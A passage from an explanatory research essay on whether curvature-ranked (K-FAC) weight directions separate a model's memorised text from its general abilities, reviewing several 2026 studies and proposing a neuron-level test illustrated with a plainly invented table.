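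These results suggest that much of the model's general ability depends on weight directions that many inputs share, and much of its recitation on directions that few inputs use. Facts and arithmetic fall in between. Goodfire describes the method as immature and sometimes heavy-handed. It could also remove general skills that the model rarely uses, along with the recitations.

### Does the division hold elsewhere?

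Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the test on networks small enough to calculate each layer's Fisher information exactly. They still found a division, so K-FAC's approximations alone don't explain it. But the division depended on the layer, the kind of memorisation and the data used to measure curvature.

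One experiment trained a network on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping only the top 45 or so directions in the network's first layer preserved nearly all its accuracy on photographs, but it then gave the trained label to fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cut-off separated accuracy on photographs from recall of the noise labels.

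They also tested directly whether low-ranked directions serve few inputs. If input $i$ contributes $c_i$ to the curvature of a direction, the direction's participation ratio over $n$ inputs is

$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i c_i^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all inputs contribute equally and $1/n$ if only one does. It fell about tenfold from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Photographs accounted for most of the curvature in the top directions, and noise images accounted for most of it in the bottom ones, as the explanation predicts.

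The explanation fit the results less well when the memorised examples were real photographs with wrong labels. These images contributed to high- and low-ranked directions in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones, perhaps because a mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat. When Bernstein and colleagues ranked directions across the whole network, they could separate memorisation from general ability only if they measured curvature on correctly labelled images. Wrong labels made up 10% of that training set. Any one memorised passage is a far smaller share of a language model's data, so the problem may be milder in language models.

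They also found this division in small transformers. Each prompt contained examples of a hidden mathematical rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new case. With long training, the models memorised the training rules and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the top directions in one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost ability, while the same edit to the adjacent attention layer only made performance worse. Merullo and colleagues also edited only feed-forward layers. However, Eichin and colleagues found weights important for recitation in both attention and feed-forward layers, so a K-FAC edit limited to feed-forward layers may miss part of the mechanism.

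Bernstein and colleagues then used a simple linear model to show when an edit should hurt performance. A useful feature with a weak signal can be among the same low-ranked directions as memorised noise. If few labels are wrong, removing those directions does more harm than good.

*CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) add new information to a model by changing it only along flat (low-curvature) directions, to preserve its existing abilities. If rare facts also depend on those directions, such edits could damage those facts without much effect on average performance.

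### From weight directions to neurons

None of these experiments measured whether a neuron was polysemantic. A weight direction $uv^T$ has an entry in $u$ for every neuron in the layer, so removing it can change thousands of neurons slightly. The experiments show that recitation and general ability depend on partly different directions, but not that both use the same polysemantic neuron.

Neuron-removal experiments also leave open whether recitation and general ability use different weights. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained a four-layer language model to repeat a fixed token whenever it saw a certain trigger. Five methods that remove neurons left this response intact every time, while BalancedSubnet, which removes individual weights, eliminated it. However, a version of BalancedSubnet without the penalty for harming other text left 97% of the responses, so the penalty may matter more than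 the size of the unit removed. The results therefore don't establish that the neurons also did other work, or that separating the two requires removing individual weights.

A more direct test would use the fact that each row of the edited matrices holds one neuron's input weights. The K-FAC ranking therefore splits the weights of neuron $r$ into two parts:

$$w_r = w_r^{\text{kept}} + w_r^{\text{cut}}$$

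For any token, the neuron's weighted sum is $w_r^{\text{kept}} \cdot x + w_r^{\text{cut}} \cdot x$, so an investigator can see how much each part contributes. A gated neuron has two such sums, and the investigator would split both. The table gives invented values of one sum for a neuron that fires on French and on a software licence the model has memorised.

| Text | From the kept part | From the cut part | Total |
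|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Memorised licence | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| New licences | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The neuron responds equally to French and to the memorised licence, but through different weights. The investigator would then delete only the cut part of this neuron's weights, leaving every other neuron unchanged. If recitation of the licence got worse while predictions on French and on new licences did not, the neuron would be carrying both a general feature and stored text. As a control, the investigator would delete an equally large random part of the same weights. The effect of one neuron may be too small to measure, so the test might need a group of neurons with similar splits.

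The row for new licences is essential. A neuron that detects Welsh might also respond mainly through the cut part, because Welsh is rare, but it would respond that way to new Welsh text as well as old.

It would also help to measure recitation at the tokens that depend most on memory. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) compared a model with a reference model, much as Morris and colleagues did, but token by token. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of positions with the largest advantage accounted for 30–89% of the model's total advantage over the reference. For instance, in a memorised sentence containing a phone number, most of the advantage would be on the digits, and an average over the whole sentence could hide the loss of those digits.

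A model trained with MemSinks, a method from Ghosal and colleagues, would be a good first test case. If the method works, the cut parts of a document's sink neurons should matter more for reciting that document than the cut parts of the shared neurons.
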